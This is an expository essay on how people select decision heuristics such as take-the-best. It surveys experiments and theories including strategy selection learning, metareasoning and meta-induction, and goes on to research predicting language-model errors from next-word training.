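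*Re-visions of rationality?* (Newell, 2005) proposes replacing the collection of heuristics with a single integrated model. In one model of this kind, a person gathers evidence until the evidence for one option passes a threshold. If the threshold is low, the person stops after one cue, as in take-the-best, and if it is high, they examine every cue. This model doesn't need a list of heuristics that can keep growing, but a forecaster still has to know where the person will set the threshold.

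### Inferring the heuristic from the choices

Researchers can try to find out which heuristic a person used, whatever theory explains how people select one. Todd and Gigerenzer recommended writing down several candidate heuristics, working out the choices each one implies, and comparing these with each participant's answers separately, because a group average can hide differences in the heuristics people use.

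The psychologist Arndt Bröder and his colleagues did this with a stock market game. Participants repeatedly choose between two invented companies, each described by a few yes-or-no cues, such as whether turnover has grown in recent months. They uncover the cues on a screen and may have to pay for each one. The researcher then finds the rule that best matches each person's choices. Suppose two rules disagree on ten pairs, and people misapply their rule one time in ten. If someone makes the choice that take-the-best implies on eight of those pairs, their ten choices are 9⁶, or about 530,000, times as probable under take-the-best as under the other rule. If they make five choices of each kind, both rules fit equally well. If a person uses a rule that is not on the researcher's list, the researcher may still assign them a listed rule that resembles it.

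When information was costly, Bröder classified 65 per cent of participants as using take-the-best and fewer than 10 per cent as using tallying. The design may partly explain the high figure, since participants could buy cues only in order of validity, which is the order take-the-best uses. Ben Newell and David Shanks found that participants bought fewer cues when the price went up, but still bought more on average than take-the-best requires. In a related experiment, 38 per cent paid for a useless cue. Jörg Rieskamp and Ulrich Hoffrage found that people under time pressure looked at less information and were more likely to compare the options one cue at a time.

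A figure like 65 per cent comes from classifying people by choices they have already made. The classification yields a prediction only when someone uses it to forecast choices or behaviour that were not used to classify them. Bröder and Wolfgang Gaissmaier tested one such prediction with response times. If people search their memory cue by cue and stop at the first difference, they should take longer when that difference comes later in the order. The people whose choices had been classified as "take-the-best" did respond more slowly the more cues they had to retrieve under that rule.

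Bröder's group also predicted how the share of people using take-the-best would change. They kept the price of information constant and varied the payoff from take-the-best relative to a weighted sum. Across 11 conditions in which the task was new to participants, the share rose with this relative payoff, with a correlation of 0.83. Someone who knew this trend could have estimated the share in a twelfth condition before it was run, but not which individuals would use the rule, since 15 personality measures had failed to predict that.

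The trend broke down when the payoffs changed partway through the game. Most participants kept the strategy they had learned, and a hint about the change made little difference. A forecaster who looked only at the current payoffs would have been wrong about these participants, because their choices also depended on the environment in which they had learned the strategy.

The effect of distraction was harder still to predict. If people use simple heuristics to save effort, they should use them more when they have less attention to spare. In one experiment, however, 60 per cent of undistracted participants used take-the-best, compared with only 26 per cent of those who had to count the nines in a stream of digits. Bröder's explanation was that both strategies were easy to apply, but distraction prevented people from working out that take-the-best paid slightly better. In a later experiment,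 where participants had to recall the cues instead of reading them on a screen, distraction increased the use of take-the-best. The explanation this time was that recalling each cue takes effort, so people stop early. The response times give this some independent support. But both effects could be present at once, and a forecaster would have to know beforehand which would be stronger. The same difficulty arises with the agent whose training could have encouraged it either to keep retrying or to save steps.

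### How the toolbox came to fit

A theorist could avoid much of this difficulty by assuming that evolution and learning have given people suitable heuristics and the ability to choose well among them. The theorist would then only need to work out which heuristic suits the environment and predict that people will use it. Maria Otworowska, Iris van Rooij and their colleagues at Radboud University asked whether any process of adaptation could reliably produce both the heuristics and the ability to choose among them.

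Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2019), in *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox*, describe an environment as a set of situations. In each situation, various events are present or absent, and some of the possible actions are satisfactory. A heuristic is a list of cues that a person checks in order, taking the action linked to the first cue that applies, or a default action if none does. The toolbox contains several heuristics and a selector, which checks cues in the same way to choose a heuristic. The toolbox's ecological rationality is the share of situations in which it leads to a satisfactory action.

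An environment with only ten events and ten actions allows 4.3 × 10⁴⁵ toolboxes, and with 40 events there are 6.0 × 10⁸⁶, more than the number of elementary particles in the universe. A clever method can sometimes search a set this large by skipping nearly all the possibilities, but Otworowska and colleagues proved that finding a well-fitted toolbox is NP-hard. Nobody knows a method for solving any NP-hard problem that is both fast and reliable in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The university's announcement, *Hard to solve a Rubik's cube?* (2017), compares the task to planning a travelling salesman's route. For a problem of size 60, a method that needs 2⁶⁰ steps would take about 37 million years at 1,000 steps per second, while one that needs 60² steps would finish in under four seconds.

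The proof relies on Dominating Set, a problem known to be NP-hard. It asks whether k fire stations can be placed so that every town on a map has one in the town itself or in a neighbouring town. A simplified version of the argument turns the map into an environment. Each town becomes both a situation and a cue, and its cue is present in its own situation and in those of its neighbours. The right response is "act" in all these situations and "wait" in one extra situation where no cue is present. A heuristic that checks only k cues and always responds correctly must check, for each town, at least one cue that is present in that town's situation. Placing fire stations in the k towns that match those cues therefore covers the whole map. A fast and reliable method for finding well-fitted toolboxes could thus be used to solve the fire-station problem.

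Rich and colleagues show that the problem remains NP-hard even if there are only two actions, if a well-fitted toolbox is certain to exist, or if the required share of satisfactory actions is low but above zero. It also remains NP-hard if the environment changes by one event, situation or action at a time and the toolbox was well fitted before each change. A small change in the environment can require rearranging the whole toolbox, so a process that makes small improvements one at a time can get stuck.

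These results are especially awkward for the Berlin group, because Gigerenzer and others had argued that NP-hardness rules out rival theories of the mind. But the results don't favour those rivals. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020) argue in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* that the same problem affects two other proposals: that people make the best use of limited mental resources, and that the mind consists of many specialised parts.

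NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and human environments may be easier. *Adapting the Adaptive Toolbox* (Sweers, 2015) found that a person can apply a finished toolbox quickly, and that adaptation can build one efficiently if the environment meets certain restrictions. Toolbox theorists would then have to show that real environments meet those restrictions. Simulations give some reason for doubt. In *How did Homo Heuristicus become ecologically rational?* (Otworowska, Sweers and colleagues, 2015), toolboxes evolved on a computer. The preliminary result was that they became good enough to survive but not ecologically rational. According to Sweers, the simulated environment was simple, and a perfect toolbox existed because another toolbox determined the single correct action in each situation.

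A defender might reply that people plainly do use heuristics well, as when they catch a ball. Rich and colleagues answer that researchers choose both the task and the environment in such examples, and that it is not hard to find a heuristic that suits a chosen environment. They also reject luck as an explanation. A fair coin could land tails 100 times in a row, but nobody would attribute that to chance without first checking the coin. They consider the toolbox theory incomplete rather than refuted.

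Until someone fills this gap, the fact that a heuristic would serve people well in an environment is weak evidence that they will use it there. The proof holds whether evolution or learning builds the toolbox, so the same caution applies to the rules an AI model learns in training.

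## Theories of how a heuristic is selected

How people pick the right tool is still "a central challenge for any toolbox model", according to *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*. Lee Roy Beach and Terence Mitchell suggested in 1978 that a person estimates the benefit of each strategy, subtracts the time and effort it takes, and uses the strategy with the largest remainder. Rieskamp (2008), in *The importance of learning when making inferences*, objects that nobody has turned this idea into a quantitative model. The person would have to put money, accuracy and effort on a single scale, and would need a strategy for doing that, which brings back Feeney's regress. Later theories avoid the regress in different ways, and most imply definite predictions about what happens when the environment changes.

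### Learning from reward

Rieskamp and Otto (2006), in *SSL*, replaced the calculation with learning. In their theory, strategy selection learning, each strategy i has a strength qₜ(i) on trial t. The person uses a strategy with a probability equal to its share of the total strength:

pₜ(i) = qₜ(i) / Σⱼ qₜ(j)

After the trial, the person adds the payoff rₜ(i) to the strength of the strategy they used and leaves the others alone:

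qₜ₊₁(i) = qₜ(i) + rₜ(i) if the person used strategy i, and qₜ₊₁(i) = qₜ(i) otherwise.

A strategy's starting strength is the payoff for a correct answer multiplied by w, which measures how slowly the person changes their mind, and by β, the share the person initially gives to that strategy. Suppose that w is 18, and the person gives 15 of it to a weighted sum and 3 to take-the-best. Take-the-best then needs at least 12 successes to become as strong as the weighted sum. The theory also allows for people occasionally misapplying a strategy.

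*Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2017) describes one of Rieskamp and Otto's experiments, in which people made 168 choices between two investments and learned after each whether they had won. Take-the-best was the better strategy in one environment, and the weighted sum was better in the other. The better strategy won 92 per cent of the time and the other 58 per cent. People's choices agreed with take-the-best more and more often in the first environment and less and less often in the second.

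This gradual change is evidence against the idea that people work out costs and benefits beforehand. Rieskamp found clearer evidence in a share-picking game by Ben Newell, Nicola Weston and David Shanks. For each choice, the 24 players could buy up to six cues at 1 penny each, and they won 7 pence if they chose correctly. Anyone who bought all six cues could keep at most 1 penny, while someone who bought none and guessed would average 3.5 pence. People who had worked this out beforehand would have used a frugal strategy from the start. But Rieskamp estimated that the players began with a 59 per cent preference for the weighted sum, and take-the-best described their choices best only towards the end.

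### How long an old strategy should last

The theory's most distinctive forecast concerns a change of environment. Suppose that a person's old strategy has a strength of 90 and a new one has a strength of 10. The environment changes, so that the old strategy now earns 0 per trial and the new one earns 1. Strengths never fade. If the new strategy has strength q, the person uses it with probability q/(90 + q), so its strength grows on average by that amount per trial. Treating trials as continuous time,

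dq/dt = q/(90 + q), which gives t = 90 ln(q/10) + (q − 10).

The person chooses the new strategy half the time once q = 90, after 90 ln 9 + 80 ≈ 278 trials. By then they have used the new strategy about 80 times and the old one about 198 times without reward. The delay grows with past success. With initial strengths of 900 and 100, the person starts with the same 90 per cent preference for the old strategy but needs about 2,780 trials to reach the halfway point.

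So the theory forecasts how long the old strategy will persist as well as the fact that it will. The length depends heavily on details that a forecaster might think minor:

| Assumption | Trials until the new strategy reaches half |
|---|---|
| The old strategy earns 0 and strengths never fade | about 280 |
| The old strategy loses 1 per use and strengths never fade | about 80 |
| The old strategy earns 0 and every strength fades by 7 per cent per trial | a little over 40 |

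Someone who chooses among these assumptions after watching the person can explain almost any delay. To predict the delay, a forecaster has to decide beforehand whether a failure counts as a loss or as nothing, and how fast people forget.

Rieskamp compared the theory with results from Bröder and Stefanie Schiffer's version of the stock market game, in which the payoffs changed for half of the participants after 80 of their 160 choices. When the payoffs first favoured take-the-best and then the weighted sum, Rieskamp classified only 27 per cent of participants as using the weighted sum in the second half. When the change went the other way, he classified 65 per cent as using take-the-best. Bröder and Schiffer had not found this switch to take-the-best, because they compared people's choices with several strategies that weigh many cues, whereas Rieskamp used only one. The choice of candidate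 strategies therefore affected whether people appeared to adapt.

Strategy selection learning can explain the difference between the groups. People in the first group had built up a strong preference for take-the-best, so they seldom tried the alternative or found out that it now paid better. People in the second group had no strong preference after 80 choices, so they could switch strategies easily.

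However, the delay the theory predicted was too long. In Rieskamp's simulation, which used the strengths estimated for the first group, the weighted sum became the more likely choice only about 100 trials after the end of the experiment, and people were adapting faster than that. A version in which strengths fade by an average of 7 per cent per trial fit the group's choices better. But by Akaike's criterion, which penalises extra parameters, adding the fading improved the model for only 30 of the 120 participants. Rieskamp also estimated each person's parameters from choices made both before and after the change. A stricter test would estimate them from the first 80 choices and forecast the other 80.

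The theory answers part of the critics' objection because it contains a selection rule that needs no further rule to operate it. But the theorist still has to supply the strategies and the starting preferences. The average starting preference for take-the-best was 41 per cent in Newell's game and 61 per cent in Bröder and Schiffer's. Rieskamp suggests that the cost of information was more obvious in the second game, which is plausible, but this explanation came after the estimates. The theory also doesn't define how similar a new situation must be to an old one for the old strengths to carry over.

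### What memory rules out

Julian Marewski and Lael Schooler argued in *Cognitive niches* (2011) that memory and the environment together limit which strategies a person can use. A strategy's cognitive niche is the set of situations in which they provide the information it needs. When comparing two cities, someone who recognises both cannot use the recognition heuristic, and someone who remembers no facts about either cannot use take-the-best. Speed, effort and accuracy then influence the choice among the remaining strategies.

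To apply this, a forecaster has to know what people will remember. Link, Marewski and Schooler (2016), in *An Ecological Model of Memory and Inferences*, predicted it from Wikipedia. For each pairing of a European city with a feature, such as Berlin and "airport", they counted the pages that mentioned the city, the feature and both. They then calculated how active the memory should be:

A = −6.11 + 0.69 × [ln N(both) + ln(N(both) × N(all) / (N(city) × N(feature)))]

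The first logarithm grows with the number of pages that mention both the city and the feature. The second grows when the two appear together more often than chance would produce. The probability of remembering the fact is 1/(1 + e^(−A/0.83)), so a fact with A = 0 has an even chance of being remembered. If twice as many pages mentioned both and the other counts stayed the same, A would rise by about 0.96 and that fact's chance would rise from 50 to about 76 per cent.

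Link and colleagues fitted the formula's constants to the answers of 128 people, then used the same constants to predict the answers of 73 others about 616 pairs. The correlation between the predicted and actual rates of remembering was 0.72, as high as in the first group. For the time people took to answer, the correlation fell from 0.62 in the first group to 0.34 in the second. Both groups judged the same cities, so the test shows that the formula works for new people but leaves open whether it works for new facts.

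This is an advance prediction about the input to strategy selection, but nobody in the test had to choose a strategy. In *The Cognitive Niches of Knowledge-Based Decision Strategies*, Link and Marewski go further by simulating where each strategy could be used, given what the formula predicts people will remember.

The niche theory and reward learning imply different patterns after the environment changes. If the new environment contains only unfamiliar names, take-the-best becomes unusable at once, however often it succeeded before. If the old strategy can still be used but gives wrong answers, its niche is intact and the theory gives no reason for the person to drop it. Niches can also overlap, as when someone remembers enough to use either take-the-best or tallying. Marewski (2010) ran separate experiments on whether accuracy, effort and time determine the choice in such cases. The theory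 therefore shortens the list of usable heuristics, sometimes to one. When more than one remains, it leaves the critics' question open.

### Predicting payoffs from features

In strategy selection learning, a person discovers which strategy works best on average. Lieder and Griffiths propose that people instead learn which strategy suits which problem, a theory they call rational metareasoning. The value of using strategy s on a problem is the expected usefulness of the resulting decision minus the cost of the time it takes:

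V(s, problem) = E[U | s, problem] − γ × E[T | s, problem]

Here U is the payoff, T is the time, and γ is what a unit of time is worth, which people learn from how much they have been earning per second. People can't observe V before acting, so they predict it from features f₁, f₂ and so on that they can see in the problem:

V(s, problem) ≈ Σₖ aₖ,ₛ fₖ − γ × Σₖ bₖ,ₛ fₖ

The weights a and b record how each feature has correlated with the strategy's payoff and running time. To choose, the person draws a plausible set of weights at random from their current beliefs and uses the strategy with the highest predicted value. Because the draw is random, they still try strategies they know little about.

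In an invented example, each second costs a person 1 penny, take-the-best takes 2 seconds and the weighted sum takes 6. Where one cue is far more reliable than the others, the person expects from experience to earn 9 pence with take-the-best and 10 with the weighted sum. Subtracting the cost of time leaves 7 and 4 pence, so take-the-best is the better choice. Where the cues are about equally reliable, the expected earnings are 5 and 10 pence, which leaves 3 and 4, so the weighted sum is better. The person can switch strategies from one problem to the next without having to unlearn anything first.

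To find an environment in which this would matter, Lieder and Griffiths simulated both theories in 11 environments, ranging from problems that only take-the-best solves to those that only the weighted sum solves. With an even mixture, a reward learner did no better than chance, because each strategy succeeded half the time, while the metareasoning model stayed above 60 per cent. They then had 100 people make 100 loan decisions each in the even mixture. The two strategies disagreed on every decision, and people made the choice that suited the problem 76 per cent of the time, rising from 70 per cent in the first ten decisions to 80 per cent in the last ten.

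The result is strong evidence against the theory that people learn a single average for the whole environment. It is weaker evidence for metareasoning, because people were right 73 per cent of the time on the first decision, before they had any feedback. They may have already known when to use each strategy, or they may have used a single strategy that works on both kinds of problem and was not on the researchers' list. Lieder and Griffiths acknowledge the second possibility.

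Lieder and Griffiths avoided this weakness in their sorting experiment by having participants name the strategy they would use. They taught 100 people two methods of putting numbers in order. Cocktail sort is quick when a list is short or nearly in order, and merge sort is quicker for a long list in nearly reverse order. Cocktail sort was faster on most of the practice lists, so someone who learned only how well each method did on average would keep choosing it. Before running the experiment, Lieder and Griffiths simulated many possible designs and chose one for which the theories made different predictions. The metareasoning model predicted that about 70 per cent of people would match the method to the list, while reward learning predicted that people would consistently fail to. In the experiment, 83 per cent matched the method to the list. Participants chose merge sort for 82 per cent of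 the long, nearly reversed lists and for fewer than 30 per cent of the lists on which it was slower.

In another experiment, people played gambles in an online casino, where they could study the possible payoffs or pick at random. At first, half of the games had high stakes, and the rest weren't worth studying. Then the high-stakes games disappeared, leaving the low-stakes games as the only way to win points. The model predicted that people would start to study the low-stakes games, and the share they studied rose from 49 per cent just after the change to 59 per cent five minutes later. But the model predicted that people would study 20 to 30 per cent more games than they did.

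Reward learning still does better where every problem is of the same kind. On the data from Rieskamp and Otto's experiment, its average squared error was less than half that of the metareasoning model. A forecaster would therefore want to know how varied the problems in an environment are before choosing a theory.

Metareasoning depends on the features used to describe a problem, and Lieder and Griffiths chose these themselves for each task. For sorting, they used a list's length and how nearly it was in order. For the investments, they used the reliability of the best cue and two measures of how far the cues disagreed. They list this as a major limitation. The choice of categories also strongly affected a rival model in the sorting study, Jeff Shrager and Robert Siegler's SCADS, which links strategies to types of problem. With simple categories such as "long list" and "nearly sorted list",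 SCADS did not predict that people would adapt. When Lieder and Griffiths gave it categories made for the experiment, such as "long and reversed", one version adapted in 59 per cent of simulations.

Features also determine what the theory predicts after a change. If a person notices something that distinguishes the new problems from the old, they can learn about the new ones separately. Otherwise, their old predictions carry over and they keep using the same heuristic, much as in strategy selection learning. This partly answers the objection that nothing determines the heuristic. The theory still leaves open what the person notices, but an experimenter can sometimes test that without looking at the person's strategies.

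Researchers have also begun to explain where the list of strategies comes from. *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* describes a method that derives strategies from the costs and rewards of a gambling task. The method arrived at take-the-best and the weighted sum without being given them, and the researchers tested its predictions on more than 2,300 people. Another theory holds that people build new strategies when they come to see a task differently. Xie and Moss set out to test it again in *Task representation and individual differences affect strategy selection and problem-solving performance*. A forecaster who accepts this theory has to first predict how people will see the task.

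### Following the best record

The philosophers Gerhard Schurz and Paul Thorn wanted a selection rule that works even when people cannot tell what kind of environment they are in. In *Cognitive success*, Schurz (2014) argues that changing environments create a dilemma for ecological rationality. A heuristic suited to one environment needs a second method to detect when the environment has changed, and that method has to work across environments. Todd and Gigerenzer's advice on when to use each heuristic often requires information that people are unlikely to have. For example, they recommend the recognition heuristic where recognition is right more than half the time, but Schurz points out that people do not know in advance how often it is right.

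Schurz proposes meta-induction, which means using methods' past success to predict which will succeed in future. Someone using it records how well every available method has predicted so far and combines the methods' next predictions, giving more weight to those with better records. In an abstract quoted in *A Meta-Inductive Approach to Hume's Problem of Induction*, Schurz reports that some rules of this kind perform nearly as well as the best accessible method in any possible world.

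Such guarantees rest on well-established mathematics. Suppose that m methods each make n predictions, scored from 0 to 1, and that each round's predictions are combined in a weighted average, with weights that grow exponentially with each method's total score at a suitable rate. If an average of predictions never scores worse than the average of their scores, the combined prediction falls short of the best single method by at most √(ln m / (2n)) per round on average. Over 100 rounds, this is about 0.06 for two methods and 0.12 for 20. The proof does not assume that the environment stays the same.

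Copying the method with the best record so far has no such guarantee. In one example, exactly one of two methods, A and B, is right in each round. A fails when their records are tied, and otherwise the method that is ahead fails. Each method is right half the time, but a person who copies the leader and chooses A in a tie is always wrong.

The guarantee is weaker than it sounds if the environment changes permanently. Suppose an old method is always right for the first 1,000 rounds and always wrong for the next 1,000, while a new method does the reverse. The new method's total of correct answers catches up only at the end, so the person keeps favouring the old method for nearly all of the second 1,000 rounds. The guarantee still holds, because neither method was right more than half the time overall. The person would switch sooner if they gave recent results more weight, but someone would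 then have to decide which results count as recent, as with forgetting in strategy selection learning.

Meta-induction is mainly a theory of how people should choose, so using it to forecast what they will do requires separate evidence that they follow it. It needs no list of features, but it needs a fixed list of methods. Sterkenburg, in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, argues that Schurz's case requires a kind of optimality that still holds when new methods join the pool. A method invented in round 1,000 has no record for the first 999 rounds, and it is unclear what weight it should start with. Cooper's worry about a toolbox that can always grow also applies here.

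### Doing without a toolbox

Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, drop both the list of heuristics and the rule for selecting among them. Their method, Ecologically Rational Meta-learned Inference (ERMI), starts from the environment and trains a neural network to cope with it:

1. A language model such as Claude 2, from the AI company Anthropic, invents everyday prediction tasks, for instance estimating a person's weight from the calories they eat.
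2. The language model fills in examples with what it takes to be the true answers. It does not imitate people's guesses.
3. The researchers train a second network on about 10,000 such tasks for each kind of learning, so that it becomes good at picking up a new task from a few examples.
4. They freeze the network and give it the tasks that psychologists have given to people.

When the tasks involved learning how one quantity depends on another, about 75 per cent of the invented relationships were straight lines, most of them rising and passing close to zero. The trained network had an average squared error of 0.93 on falling lines and 0.53 on rising ones. People also find rising lines easier. In an experiment where people saw scattered points and drew the curve they thought lay behind them, the network came closer to their drawings than a similar network trained on a mixture of curves that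 researchers specified by hand. Its squared error was 0.017 within the range of the points and 0.022 beyond it, compared with 0.026 and 0.042 for the other network. Across 15 experiments on learning and decision making, Jagadish and colleagues found that ERMI predicted people's individual choices better than several established models.

Psychologists knew many of these human patterns long before, but the network did not learn them from human answers. In some comparisons, the researchers adjusted only how randomly it chose. The results therefore support the theory in the same way that running catches support the gaze heuristic. One reason for doubt is that the language model learned from text that people wrote, so its invented tasks may reflect people's expectations of the world as well as the world itself. A network trained on those tasks could resemble people partly for that reason. Jagadish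 and colleagues compared the invented tasks with real data sets and found similar statistics, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

ERMI predicts that people's errors on a new task will lean towards patterns common in training, such as expecting a line to rise. Researchers can calculate the size of these errors by running the network before testing anyone. How quickly the network would detect a change halfway through a task probably depends on whether its training tasks contained such changes.

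Without a toolbox, the theorist doesn't have to explain which heuristic a person selects, but does have to decide which tasks make up the person's environment. A different language model or different instructions might produce a different mixture of tasks, and so a different learner. A critic can inspect those 10,000 tasks before anyone runs the experiment, but can't do the same for a heuristic that a theorist adds to the toolbox afterwards. However, the network doesn't come with a rule like take-the-best, which someone could use to work out by hand which pairs of cities a person will get wrong.

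## Inferring a model's weaknesses from the task it was trained on

Jagadish and colleagues predicted people's errors from a collection of everyday tasks, without listing any heuristics. Researchers can do something similar for language models, with the advantage of knowing what task developers trained the models to do. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) used that task to predict which mistakes models would make.

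They call this the teleological approach, after the Greek word for goal, and illustrate it with an example from biology. Clark's nutcrackers bury thousands of seeds each year and have to find them months later. Scrub jays depend much less on buried seeds, so we would expect nutcrackers to have better spatial memory, and experiments show that they do. For a language model, the corresponding facts are its training task (predicting the next word), its training data (Internet text) and its architecture (a neural network).

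### Why likely answers should be easier

Next-word training adjusts a model to give a higher probability to the word that really came next in each passage. A model trained this way should produce the most probable output for a given input. By Bayes's rule, that is the output with the largest value of

P(input | output) × P(output).

The second factor is how common the output is as a piece of text. This should make no difference in a deterministic task, where only one answer is correct. For example, the rot-13 cipher moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so "chanted" becomes "punagrq". No other word produces those letters, so P(input | output) is zero for every wrong answer.

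McCoy and colleagues argued that a trained network is unlikely to learn such probabilities exactly. Suppose a model has learned the cipher imperfectly, so that it treats "punagrq" as only 20 times as probable if the hidden word is "chanted" as if it is "changed". If "changed" is 100 times as common in that kind of sentence, the model will rate it 5 times as probable as "chanted", the right answer. A model that has learned the cipher better, with a ratio of 1,000 instead of 20, will rate "chanted" 10 times as probable as "changed". But it will still make mistakes when the wrong word is more than 1,000 times as common as the right one. Better models should therefore make fewer of these errors, and the remaining errors should occur where the right answer is increasingly improbable.

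This reasoning led to three predictions:

- **Output probability.** Models will be more accurate when the correct answer is likely text.
- **Task probability.** Models will be more accurate on common tasks than on rare ones of equal complexity, because they have had more examples to learn from.
- **Input probability.** Models will sometimes be more accurate on likely inputs, but this effect will be weaker, because networks can often handle inputs they have not met before.

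### The first results

To test the first prediction, McCoy and colleagues took 100 sentences from a news service and made two versions of each. For the less likely version, they replaced some words with improbable ones of the same length, so "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" They then shuffled the words of that version to make a very unlikely one. They used simple instructions and tasks that a short computer program could solve. The table gives some of the results for GPT-4, a leading model from OpenAI at the time.

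| Task | What varied | Accuracy on the likely or common version | Accuracy on the unlikely or rare version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding rot-13 | Answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | Answer | 97% | 53% |
| Swapping each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | Answer | 83% | 2% |
| Encoding in rot-13 | Input | 21% | 11% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | Variant of the task | 42% | 23% |

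With 100 sentences in each condition, the 38-percentage-point gap in decoding is more than six times its standard error. The 10-point gap in encoding is only about twice its standard error, which fits the prediction that the input matters less.

The effect of task probability was even larger. Rot-12 is no harder to decode than rot-13, but rot-13 appears over 100 times as often on the Internet, where people use it to hide spoilers. A person who understood how to decode one shift could decode them all, but GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages only for shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common. For each of the other 22 shifts, it decoded fewer than 3 per cent.

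The wrong answers also had the predicted form. GPT-4 answered "their names were changed for security reasons" when the correct answer was "their names were chanted for security reasons". When it could barely decode a message, it sometimes produced a famous quotation, in one case the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy.

For a counting task, the theory's prediction differed from the obvious one, that longer lists are harder to count. McCoy and colleagues expected models to do better when the right answer was a number that people often write, such as 100, than when it was a smaller but rarer one, such as 59. GPT-4's accuracy had an absolute correlation of 0.84 with the number's frequency and 0.70 with its size. All five models they eventually tested showed this pattern except Meta's Llama 3.

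### What counted as an advance prediction

The 2023 paper presented the predictions and the results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 together, so its publication date does not show whether the predictions came first. Some of the failures were also already known. Earlier studies had found that models do better on arithmetic and factual questions whose contents appear often in the training data, and another paper had described how GPT-4 fails at planning because it produces one word at a time. McCoy and colleagues cite this work. They also list eight other weaknesses, such as repeating memorised sentences, most of them taken from existing research. Their theory can explain these eight weaknesses, but it did not predict them.

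The later journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), provides a cleaner test because it added Claude 3, Llama 3 and Google's Gemini 1.0 after the predictions were in print. The probability of the answer had a significant effect in all but two comparisons across five tasks. The exceptions were Gemini 1.0 on ciphers, where it got everything wrong, and Claude 3 on forming acronyms. Claude 3 could decode some rare shifts, though it still did best at a shift of 13. The probability of the input had little effect on most tasks but a large one when models had to give a public figure's birthday. That fits the theory, because a birthday can't be worked out from a name, so a model must have encountered that person in its training data.

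These were advance predictions, but someone with no theory could have made most of them by assuming that new models would fail in the same way as GPT-4. Correct predictions about a model trained differently would be stronger evidence for the theory.

The theory is also hard to refute. McCoy and colleagues predict only which of two cases will be harder, not how often a model will fail, and they chose tasks that they expected to cause errors. They count any setting with the predicted gap in accuracy as support, even if the gap disappears in other settings where the model gets everything right. A model that gets everything wrong also shows no gap, as happened with two smaller models on most tasks. Only results from models with middling accuracy could realistically refute the theory. If such models often did equally well on likely and unlikely answers, or better on unlikely ones, the theory would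 be wrong.

### What became of the effect

OpenAI trained o1, released in 2024, to reason at length before answering. It used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results instead of for matching a given text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, gave an early version of o1 many of the same tasks. It decoded 92 per cent of the messages with the most likely answers and 47 per cent of those with the least likely. It was far more accurate than GPT-4, but the gap between likely and unlikely answers was at least as wide as GPT-4's.

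The performance gap between common and rare tasks seemed to have disappeared. The researchers suspected that the tasks had become too easy to reveal it, so they made two of them harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order. It decoded rot-13 and rot-12 about equally well when the answers were likely, but did better on rot-13 when they were unlikely. Critics of ecological explanations would be suspicious that the researchers designed these tests after the first ones had failed to show a gap. But the researchers' explanation implied that the gap would return once accuracy fell, and it might not have.

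The length of o1's reasoning gave further evidence. The model formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100 per cent accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9 per cent accuracy, but wrote much more reasoning for the second letters. There was a similar difference when it decoded ciphers, but not in the other three kinds of task.

Studies of other reasoning models found the same tendency. *CipherBank* (2025) tested models on nine ciphers. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, averaged 58 out of 100, compared with 18 for DeepSeek-V3, a chat model from the same company. Models generally did better on familiar text, such as lines from Shakespeare, than on the kind of private data people would want to encrypt. The two kinds of text may differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison of matched sentences. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) found more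 direct evidence in R1's written reasoning. R1 often wrote that its decoding might be wrong because the result "does not make sense in English". It also failed in all five attempts to encode a message with a shift of three, even though its intermediate steps were correct.

*Strategy-Induct* (2026) reports that instructions describing a strategy improved decoding most on the less common shifts. These instructions also helped weaker reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3-mini on its lowest reasoning setting. But at a shift of 10, the instructions helped one large model and hurt another.

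Newer models have improved on GPT-4's low scores. In April 2026, Sweigart found in *Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?* that even models answering without extended reasoning could read a short rot-13 message. The test was informal and used an ordinary sentence in the most common cipher, where the theory predicts the fewest errors. None of these later studies repeats the comparison of likely and unlikely answers on the leading models of 2026, so it is unclear whether those models still show the effect on harder tasks. Researchers can keep a test from becoming too easy by raising the difficulty until the model fails. Dai and Fan do this in *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* by asking models to count longer and longer runs of symbols.

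### A direction without a rule

McCoy and colleagues don't need a theory of strategy selection because they make no claim about which rule a model uses. They say that models behave as if they combined the two probabilities in Bayes's rule, and that the real process may be quite different. One model might have memorised which letter replaces which in rot-13. Another might shift each letter correctly and then replace odd-looking words with more likely ones. Both would do better on likely sentences, but only the second could decode an unfamiliar shift.

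Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, tried to separate such possibilities by having GPT-4 write out its reasoning as it decoded shift ciphers. Its accuracy reflected the answer's probability, memorisation and step-by-step reasoning that sometimes went wrong. GPT-4 was almost perfect on an equivalent task with numbers instead of letters, so a general inability to shift can't explain its failures. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) examines three simpler candidates: how common a word is, how often it follows the words just before it, and how close its meaning is to the context. Researchers can calculate a score for each in advance, then check how well it accounts for a model's behaviour at different points in training.

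A more general account of learned rules predicts even less about which rule a model will use. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) attributes many failures of neural networks to shortcuts, which are learned rules that score well in the training environment by using a feature that is not essential to the task. For example, a network that has mostly seen cows on grass may recognise them by the grass and fail to recognise a cow on a beach.

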